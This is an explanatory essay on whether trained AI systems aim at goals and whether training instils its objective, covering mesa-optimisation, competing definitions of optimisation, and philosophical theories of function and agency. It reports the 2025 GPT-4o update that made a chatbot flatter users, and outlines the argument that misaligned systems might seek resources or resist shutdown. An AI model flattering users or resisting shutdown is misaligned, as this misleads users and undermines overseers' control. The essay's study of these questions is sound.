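# Whether trained AI systems are optimisers with purposes, and whether training achieves the goal it optimises for

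## The assumption, and what happens when an AI system is trained

Researchers and journalists often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a machine for achieving a purpose that its makers put into it. In this description, developers choose a goal, training instils it, and the finished system pursues it. The description does little harm for a simple chess program. But developers train today's large AI models rather than writing them line by line, and for these models it combines several claims about what training does, how well it works, whether the trained system aims at anything, and whether that aim is the goal that training scored it on.

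### From Wiener to the textbooks

An early and much-repeated statement comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) considered machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want, and not just something that looks like it. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner knew to stop it. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win a "nominal victory on points" but sacrifice national survival if the rules left survival out.

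In both cases the machine does what its makers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. Wiener also described a draughts program of the time that learned. It rated each move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. Between games it reviewed the record to find the weights that best matched won games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Winning was the standard for changing the weights, and the weights chose the moves. Modern training also uses a standard to change the weights, which then determine what the system does.

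The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this approach to building AI the "standard model". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that AI practitioners have designed systems to optimise "a fixed, known objective" since the field began. He criticises the model because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. Like Wiener's warning, this criticism is about the objective people give the machine, and it leaves in place the assumption that the machine will adopt that objective.

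The assumption is most explicit in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision maker an "agent" in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, they give the agent the "sole objective" of maximising its total reward over the long run. In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they state without qualification that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." The same chapter includes their reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. They advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game.

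Sutton and Barto also make the more modest claim that reward is the primary basis for altering the policy, the mapping from situations to actions that the agent carries out. If an action brings low reward, the learning method may change the policy so that it selects a different action in that situation next time. This claim describes a procedure, whereas "sole objective" describes the agent. Sutton and Barto tell readers to distinguish reinforcement learning as a problem from the methods that solve it, and say that mixing the two causes many confusions. Reward defines the goal of the problem, but that doesn't settle whether the policy a method produces has that goal. The textbook's wording makes this question easy to miss.

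### How training changes a model

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Current general-purpose AI is built on neural networks, which consist of simple processing units arranged in layers. Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, none of them set by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers choose the layout and the data, while the patterns that the layers pick out, such as edges and then faces in an image, emerge from the training procedure.

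The training procedure needs a score, usually a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this method to finding low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again.

One parameter is enough to show a step. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a caller will wait on a helpline by multiplying the number of callers ahead by a parameter θ. The data hold a single record: 2 callers ahead, 6 minutes' wait. If θ starts at 1, the model predicts 2 minutes, which is 4 too few. The loss, half the squared error, is

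L = ½(6 − 2θ)² = ½ × 4² = 8.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast L changes as θ grows. Here it equals −2(6 − 2θ) = −8, and the minus sign means that raising θ lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts from θ the gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1,

new θ = 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

The model now predicts 3.6 minutes, and the loss has dropped from 8 to 2.88. A second step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04, and further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the prediction is exact. The steps have to be small, because a learning rate of 0.6 would have moved θ to 5.8 on the first step and raised the loss to 15.68.

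Training a large model applies the same update rule to all its parameters at once, usually with a small random batch of data at each step. The loss can have many valleys, and gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum, the bottom of whichever valley it enters. In the helpline case, the loss determines the direction and size of each change to θ during training, but the finished formula multiplies the number of callers by 3 and doesn't refer to the loss.

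Developers of language models begin with pre-training. The model receives some text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come next, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. This stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model learns more than word frequencies. For instance, web text contains passages in two languages side by side, and a model that can translate predicts them better. But a pre-trained model is still awkward to use. When given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions, because text often continues that way.

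Post-training is meant to make the pretrained model useful. Developers first train the model further on examples of good responses, then often apply reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. For taste and helpfulness, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward.

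In the simplest form of the update, the policy gradient, the model generates responses and the training program adjusts the parameters to make each response more probable in proportion to its reward. For example, a customer-service model might face a customer who has no right to a refund. It can promise one anyway or explain the refusal, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of the promise at p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.50 at θ = 0. Customers rate the promise 1 and the refusal 0. The gradient of the expected reward is then p(1 − p) = 0.25, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves θ to 0.25 and raises the probability of promising the refund from 0.50 to 0.56. More steps push it towards 1. The reward multiplies the change to θ but is never an input to the model.

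### Purpose, objective and goal

Ordinary talk of "the AI's goal" conflates three things in the refund case. The *intended purpose* is what the developers want the system to do, which is to solve customers' problems honestly and at a cost the company can afford. The *training objective* is the numerical score that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model, here the average rating. The *learned goal*, which some papers call the "mesa-objective", is whatever outcome, if any, the trained system itself steers towards. That might be solved problems, high ratings, or a customer who feels pleased when the chat closes. The system might also have no such goal, only habits such as apologising early and agreeing often. If most customers rate good service highly, any of these goals or habits could produce nearly the same conversations during training.

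Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, similarly distinguish the developer's intent, the objective and the trained result. They argue that intent and objective can never fully match, because an algorithm needs an explicit function, while human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated. Learning the function from human judgements does not solve this, since the resulting reward model is only an approximation. For example, Hanada describes how a language model given too much reinforcement learning can produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Developers therefore penalise the model for drifting far from the one they started with.

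In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's description of the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and its explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the flattery in combination, so the clicks may not have been the only cause. The episode is decent evidence that the training objective of a widely used product differed from its intended purpose. It reveals little about whether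 the model had learned a goal, because a model that aimed at thumbs-up clicks would write much the same answers as one that simply had a flattering manner.

### The four premises

With these terms in place, the description of an AI system as a machine pursuing the purpose put into it comes down to four premises:

1. Training searches for parameters that score well on an objective.
2. The search succeeds.
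3. The resulting system aims at something.
4. What it aims at is the training objective.

Success in training and having an aim are independent. The helpline formula with θ = 3 has a perfect score on its data, but few people would say it has an aim, while a beginner at chess aims to win and mostly loses. The list also doesn't include the assumption that the training objective matches the intended purpose, which is the one Wiener and Russell attack, so someone can accept all four premises and still expect the bottle factory to ruin its owner.

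People who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI agree on more of this list than their disputes suggest. Optimists accept all of it and add that developers can choose a good objective. On their view, safety depends on specifying the score carefully, because a system trained on the right score will want what that score measures. A hypothesis by Silver and colleagues (2021) partly resembles this view. A chapter in another AI textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, opens by quoting their claim that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Silver and colleagues were explaining where abilities come from, and the quotation isn't about safety. But it does treat a system's abilities as serving reward, and optimists rely on that link.

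The classic argument for worrying about misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, assumes that trained systems aim at something, but not necessarily at the training objective. Training might leave a system with some other goal that happened to go along with high scores, and a capable system could then seek resources or resist shutdown because both help with many goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) puts the argument conditionally. Learned objectives might diverge from intended ones, and the divergence could matter once systems plan strategically, but it does not follow that every capable system must seek power. This divergence could happen in two ways. Developers may choose a bad objective and get a system that pursues it faithfully, or choose a good one and get a system that pursues something else. Only the second contradicts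 the optimist's premises.

A sceptic denies that the trained system aims at anything. On this view, a language model maps text to probable text, and its "goals" are a figure of speech, as when we say water "wants" to run downhill. If the sceptic is right, the optimist and the misalignment theorist are arguing about the content of goals that do not exist. The sceptic may still fear AI because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

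Settling these disputes takes different evidence for each premise. To find out whether training searches for good scores, researchers can mostly read the algorithm, as in the helpline example, and then decide what should count as an optimiser. To find out whether the search succeeds, they can compare the loss that training reached with the lowest possible loss, both on the training data and on situations not covered in training. The lowest possible loss is zero in the helpline example, but nobody knows the exact figure for a language model trained on human text. Maier and colleagues use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the strict version of the premise that the search succeeds, in which the trained model fully satisfies its objective.

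A good score cannot show that a system aims at anything, as the helpline formula shows. Experimenters can instead block a system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. If a customer-service model loses its chat tool, switches to email, and arranges a phone call when email also fails, that is some evidence that it is steering towards an outcome. Continuing to write apologies in the disconnected chat window would be evidence against this. Researchers can also look inside the network for representations of outcomes and test whether they affect which action the system selects.

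To test whether a model's aim is its training objective, an experimenter needs cases where pursuing that objective would lead to different behaviour than pursuing other possible aims. If solved problems, pleased customers and high ratings always occur together, the experimenter can't tell from transcripts which one the model is aiming for. The experimenter could tell the model that ratings are off for the day, or set up conversations in which customers give the honest answer a low rating, and see which outcome the model pursues. Many writers also argue the point by analogy with natural selection, which favoured reproductive success but produced humans who want other things. That analogy depends on what natural selection maximises, if anything, and on how closely gradient descent resembles it.

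## What makes something an optimiser

Two of the four premises, that training searches for good scores and that the trained system aims at something, depend on what counts as searching or aiming. Researchers have proposed at least five tests. One is based on how a system works inside, and the other four are based on the results it brings about or on how well its behaviour can be predicted. The tests give the same answer for a chess program but different answers for a thermostat, so calling an AI system an "optimiser" means little until the speaker says which test applies.

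### Optimised and optimising

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan argued that a system can greatly increase the value of an objective without being an optimiser. His example was a bottle cap. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water in the bottle would spill or evaporate. The cap therefore fits a definition on which a system optimises an objective if the objective reaches a much higher value than it would if the system were absent or behaved at random. But the cap is only a rigid object, and the optimising happened earlier, when somebody designed it to keep the water in.

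Filan added the harder case of Filan's own liver. If it stopped working, Filan would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of any change to it that would raise Filan's bank balance much. Yet the liver isn't optimising the bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that the definition also fails in the other direction, because a real optimiser may make no difference to the outcome. For example, a chess program might have an identical backup that takes over if it crashes. Switching off the first program would not reduce the number of wins, but the program is still looking for winning moves while it runs.

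Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because it runs no search. Planning programs are optimisers, and so are learning algorithms, which search through possible parameters. A network that classifies images generally isn't one, even though training searched for parameters that made its errors rare.

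Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate what a system "is optimized to do", which they call its purpose, from what it optimises for, which they call its goal. Every trained AI system has a purpose in this sense, and that purpose is closer to the training objective than to the developers' intentions. (Philosophers of biology dispute whether a history of selection gives a thing a purpose in any stronger sense.) Only some systems have a goal. If training produces a network that runs its own search, the training algorithm is called the "base optimiser" and the network is called the "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek prefix meaning "below". The standard the network uses in its search is the mesa-objective, a strict version of what the previous section called a learned goal.

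Behaviour alone can't show that a system has such a goal, because any behaviour maximises some objective. A brick, for example, perfectly maximises an objective that scores 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for everything else. Hubinger gave another reason to look inside a system in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two models can behave identically in training even if one searches for ways to reach an objective and the other follows rules of thumb, and they may then act differently in new situations. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, mostly followed rules of thumb, and that it looked as if it was trying to win because training had kept the rules that won games.

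This definition is hard to apply. In the same AXRP interview, Filan, who hosts the podcast, described a route-finding program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" is a minimiser. Somebody who read only the labels would conclude that the program finds long routes, but it finds short ones. Researchers who find something that looks like an objective inside a network therefore also have to know how the network uses it. In a later review of the bottle cap essay, Filan said he knew of no definition that would let people tell from a system's mechanics alone whether it was an optimiser.

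### Selection and control

Abram Demski, the AI researcher who came up with the bottle cap example in conversation with Filan, thinks Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. *Selection vs Control* (2019) names these kinds selection and control. A selection process can try many candidates and get feedback on each, and it is judged only by the one it finally returns. Training a neural network is like this, since it doesn't matter how bad the early parameters were. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes limits the turns it can make next.

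Control needn't involve any search. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulas, without comparing alternatives. Such a missile has no goal on Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which seems odd because it pursues a target. But search helps to build strong controllers. A chess program is a controller in the game, where it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many continuations inside the computer.

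Demski admits that the distinction between selection and control has no precise formal statement. One attempt treats selection as work done in advance and control as work done live, but natural selection is a counterexample, since it tests variants on living organisms. The distinction still helps with the four premises. The claim that training searches for good scores is about selection. The claim that the trained system aims at something is mostly about control, because a deployed customer-service model gets one conversation with each customer. Blocking the model's chat tool to see whether it turns to email tests how well it controls an outcome, not whether it compares plans internally. Demski warns that a controller with no internal search could still push powerfully towards a bad outcome, although it would probably not do so by explicitly planning to betray anyone.

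### Optimisation measured by results

A different approach ignores mechanism and measures how unlikely the result was. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which gives their probabilities when nothing is optimising. Let p be the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

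optimisation power = log₂(1/p) bits.

Suppose a building has ten lights, each with its own switch, and a caretaker wants them all off. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and only one leaves every light off. If all settings are equally likely, the probability p of a result this good is 1/1,024, and the caretaker's success measures 10 bits. If the caretaker leaves one light on, 11 settings are at least as good as the result, and the figure drops to log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

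The number depends heavily on the baseline. If a timer already turns all ten lights off on nine nights out of ten, the same dark building measures only 0.15 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem when it questions what a "random try" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default probability distribution, which can describe either what would happen if nobody acted or what would follow from some default action. These two choices can give different answers, and neither is always right.

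Any outcome can look like an achievement if the preference ordering is chosen to fit it. Thirty coin flips always produce a sequence with a probability of about one in a billion, which would be a 30-bit achievement for somebody who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore adds that crediting a system with a preference should shorten the total description of what it does, and that no simpler description should work as well. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough, and "it wants to land heads" adds nothing. This condition excludes the bottle cap, which we can describe more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan found the condition uncomfortable, because a system with readable code would stop being an optimiser once somebody could predict its behaviour from the code.

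Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A building site with workers, materials and a plan is an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the workers will put it back. A computer finding the square root of two by gradient descent is another, because it will still arrive at the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap isn't one either, because spilled water doesn't go back into the bottle.

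Under Flint's definition, a system can be more or less of an optimiser. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push but not from a fence in its way, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. The definition applies to whole systems, so it doesn't settle whether a person's liver is "the optimiser". That avoids Filan's puzzle but makes the definition less useful to a developer who wants to know about one component. Even a hot metal bar that evens out its temperature seems to qualify, while a program that solves an equation for the best answer in one step seems not to, because it has no path along which anyone could disturb it.

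### Goals as a way of predicting

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Doing so is called taking the "intentional stance". The alternatives are the physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means predicting from what somebody built the thing to do. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and will find good moves. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to a thermostat, and the reason to adopt it is that no other stance would work as well.

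That last condition makes goals look like a matter of convenience. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* presents a thought experiment about Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They don't need to treat us as having beliefs, so perhaps our beliefs exist only for observers with limited minds. It answers that the Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. For AI, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people debate how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what they know about it, instead of whether it will "be an agent".

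"How much" calls for a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a candidate objective and predict how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect. At each level they use the most random behaviour that achieves that level of success, so as not to assume anything extra. In a single decision, this makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × u), where u is the action's expected value on the objective and β is the competence level. They choose the β that best predicts the real behaviour, and the score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess:

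MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of options)].

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the first term averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because MEG measures how strongly an objective shapes behaviour, not whether the system pursues or avoids it.

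MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score for the grid's reward fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even for agents that acted perfectly, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of aiming at it. These experiments were small, and the researchers expect the calculation may be intractable for complicated systems.

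In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples are weaker objections than they suggest. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering looks the same as optimal searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice has no effect on the outcome in either case, so the formula gives a score of zero. That score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as missing evidence, not as proof that a goal is absent.

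Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score depends on which variables the researcher measures. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for "aiming at" its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text is nearly pointless. A useful test of a chatbot needs an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a customer's fault gets repaired, and the researcher has to think of that outcome first. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to estimate a language model's abilities separately and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. This would help to distinguish a model that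 can't reach an outcome from one that isn't trying to.

### Seven cases

The table below applies the five tests to the same seven cases. For the bits test, "yes" means that the result is improbable and that the system's aim summarises it better than a mechanical description does.

| Case | Internal search | Bits of optimisation | Return to a target after disturbance | Intentional stance | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
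| Bottle cap | No | No, "rigid object" is simpler | No | No | Zero, it has only one option |
| Ball rolling into a valley | No | No, gravity is simpler | Yes, weakly | No, physics works better | High if rolling left or right counts as a choice |
| Thermostat | No, it follows a fixed rule | Doubtful, the rule is simple | Yes, together with the heater and room | Sometimes | High for the set temperature |
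| Chess program | Yes | Yes, compared with random moves | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | High for winning |
| Gradient descent | Yes, through parameters | Yes, compared with random parameters | Yes, but perhaps to a different valley | Partly, it predicts a low loss but not the route | High for low loss if each update counts as a choice |
| Natural selection | Disputed | Yes, if someone supplies a ranking | Sometimes, in a steady environment | Useful as shorthand | Unclear what the choices would be |
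| Chatbot | Unknown without looking inside | Yes, compared with random text | Depends on the task and the obstacle | Often | Depends on the outcome measured |

The chess program passes every test, and the bottle cap passes none. The ball shows that MEG doesn't quite measure Dennett's idea. Dennett's stance has to predict behaviour better than the physical and design stances do, whereas MEG only requires a goal-based prediction to beat random guessing. If we treat the ball's direction as a decision, predicting that it will always roll downhill easily beats random guessing, even though nobody needs a desire to explain why it rolls that way.

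Gradient descent does well enough on most of the tests that calling it an optimiser is uncontroversial, so the premise that training searches for good scores is secure. Whether a chatbot counts as an optimiser depends more on the choice of test. A sceptic who says that a language model has no goals may mean that it doesn't search over plans, while someone worried about misalignment who says it does have goals may mean that it keeps working towards an outcome when something gets in its way. Both could be right about the same model. Recovery from obstacles is the better first test of whether a trained system aims at something, because experimenters can run it today and because a system that persists can do harm whether or not it searches. Showing that the system also searches internally requires evidence from inside the network.

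### Whether natural selection qualifies

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a base optimiser. They write that, to a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive fitness, meaning an organism's effect on the reproduction of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet natural selection doesn't meet their definition of an optimiser, so either the definition is too strict or the example is a bad one. Natural selection tests variants, but nothing in nature contains a formula for fitness and scores organisms with it.

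Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint. In a footnote they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and say they don't expect it to stand up to close scrutiny. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger also warned that thinking too much about evolution and humans easily misleads people, because humans are not machine learning models. These caveats are a fair defence of the paper, whose main argument concerns neural networks, but they don't fix the definition.

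A better reply is that the definition shouldn't require an explicit objective. In the helpline example, gradient descent changed θ by 0.1 × 2(6 − 2θ) at each step. A program could reach θ = 3 by repeating that update, without ever calculating the loss. It would be strange if the program became an optimiser only when a programmer added a line to display the loss. The definition must still rule out crediting a brick with the objective of behaving like a brick. It can do this with a weaker requirement, that an observer be able to work out the objective from how the process operates, without first watching what it does and then calling that the objective. Natural selection plausibly meets this requirement, since inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common.

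A process can be an optimiser even when the best way to succeed keeps changing. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, faced an opponent that changed as it trained, but the rules for winning stayed the same, and its training was clearly optimisation. Natural selection likewise has a constant test, leaving more copies, even though what passes the test changes. In side-blotched lizards, for example, how well each throat colour does depends on which others are common, so the colours have no fixed ranking and become more and less common in a repeating cycle. Natural selection therefore counts as an optimiser in Demski's sense of selection, but the lizards show that fitness needn't rise over time, let alone reach a maximum.

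## Whether being selected for something gives a system a purpose

If natural selection and training are both optimisers, the things they produce might have purposes just because of how they arose. Biologists say that a heart is for pumping blood and that a heart which pumps badly is defective, although nobody designed it. If the same reasoning applies to neural networks, the record of a system's training might be enough evidence that the system aims at something.

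### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is what the heart is for, and the noise isn't, even though it is useful to doctors. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright suggested that the difference lies in why we have hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. We have hearts because they pump, and we would still have them if they pumped silently.

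This analysis counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls the example of a gas leak that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it poisons people, but that is not its function. The analysis also has difficulty explaining malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump doesn't result in any pumping, so pumping would not be its function and its failure to pump would not count as a malfunction.

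The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided both problems by defining function in terms of past selection. In this selected-effects theory, a thing's selected function is the past effect that explains why selection kept it. Neander defines an organ's function as whatever organs of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped in the animal's ancestors. The leak has no function because it has no such history.

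Under the definition, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to spread genes. Hearts, kidneys and eyes all helped to spread their owners' genes, but each did so in a different way, and an organ's function is its particular contribution. A body part can also lose a function. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings used for flying but are no longer for flying, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection.

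### From evolution to learning

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that functions can come from learning within an animal's lifetime as well as from evolution. If an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only the lever brings food, it will pull the lever more often. Getting food explains why the behaviour persists, so getting food is its function, even though none of the animal's ancestors ever saw a lever.

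Garson also drops the requirement that the selected things make copies of themselves. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered keep neurons that respond to either eye. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others, and they did so because they carried visual information. Garson therefore counts carrying that information as their function, even though connections between neurons don't reproduce.

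Garson still requires competition within a population, meaning a group whose members affect one another's chances of surviving. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function, because one rock's survival doesn't depend on the others. For the same reason, Garson denies that Hebb's rule, by which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected, creates new functions by itself.

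Garson's theory doesn't fit gradient descent easily. When training changed the helpline parameter θ, the new value didn't outcompete another value that existed at the same time. The theory fits the refund example better, because promising a refund could become more probable only if refusing became less probable. On this theory, then, training can more easily give functions to a model's behaviours than to its weights.

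Butlin adopts a looser condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A feature gets a function if natural selection or learning from feedback preserves it because of its effects, whether or not it had competitors. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection and unlike gas leaks, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. The looser condition seems right for networks. If damage to some weights stops a network from recognising faces, engineers will say that part of it no longer works without needing to ask whether those weights once had competitors.

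### Why an image classifier has only a function

Having a function doesn't make something an agent, or hearts would be agents. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to say what else an agent needs. Butlin sets out Dretske's account of when an output is an action as three conditions:

1. The system has internal states that go together with some feature of its environment.
2. It learns to produce that kind of output when it is in those states.
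3. It learns this partly because the states go together with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and tasty pellets strengthen the link between that state and pecking. A thermostat does not meet all three, because its makers built in the link between cold and heating, so the thermostat didn't learn it.

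AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets Dretske's conditions. In training, it gave each category a probability for each image, and the training process adjusted its weights to favour the correct label. Pictures of pandas came to produce a characteristic pattern inside the network, and training preserved the link from that pattern to the label "panda" because the pattern correlated with pandas. Yet Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal, and so concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. Anyone willing to say that AlexNet aims at correct labels won't accept this step. But Butlin also identifies a real difference between two kinds of learning, which doesn't depend on the intuition that AlexNet has no goal.

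### How a game-playing network differs

DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games, received the pixels on the screen as input and the game score as reward. Its moves changed what appeared on the screen next. Nobody gave it the correct move, so it had to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, the learning algorithm shifted the estimate in the direction of an error:

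error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Butlin explains this with a two-step example. To add numbers, suppose the program can take either a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the round, or a key, which is worth nothing but leads to a room with a chest worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the program takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. Opening the chest then gives an error of 10 and raises the estimate for opening it to 5. The next time the program takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for taking the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can't go above 1, so the program comes to prefer the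 key.

The program takes the key because of what the key makes possible later. AlexNet couldn't learn anything similar, since labelling one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training would ignore such an effect even if there were one. Butlin therefore requires an agent's outputs to come from a learning process that responds to how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. A feature such as AlexNet's panda pattern has a function but not a goal, because goals belong to the whole system, which interacts with its environment over the episode.

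This rules out some systems that look like agents. A program that plans a route through a maze using a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A network that learned to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples isn't an agent even if it plays identically, because its training, unlike DQN's, didn't use information about where moves lead. DQN remains an agent after its training stops, since its moves still come from the right kind of learning.

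But "goal" has a weak meaning here. Butlin says the account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal instead of out of habit. In the example, the program stores the number 2.25 for taking the key, which doesn't record that a chest comes next. Other reinforcement learning programs store what each action leads to and look several steps ahead. Butlin counts both kinds as agents, although only a program that looks ahead chooses the key because it predicts the chest. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* warns that calling a trained policy an agent can assume the conclusion, and readers of Butlin's account could easily make that mistake.

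### A language model with both kinds of training

A language model's pre-training resembles AlexNet's in that the feedback specifies the correct output, here the next word, and the model's guess doesn't affect which text it receives next. Butlin concludes that models with only this training aren't agents, even though each word they produce in use becomes part of their next input. The post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* argues that such models have no apparent incentive to develop abilities that span more than a single prediction.

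Reinforcement learning complicates this. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned using people's judgements of its responses, but doesn't say whether it is an agent. Within one response, InstructGPT looks like DQN. Each word becomes input for the next, and the reward arrives at the end, so training can make an early word more likely because it made a good ending possible, just as DQN's training reinforced taking the key. Across a conversation, InstructGPT looks more like the slot machine program, because training scores each response separately and the response doesn't determine the next prompt.

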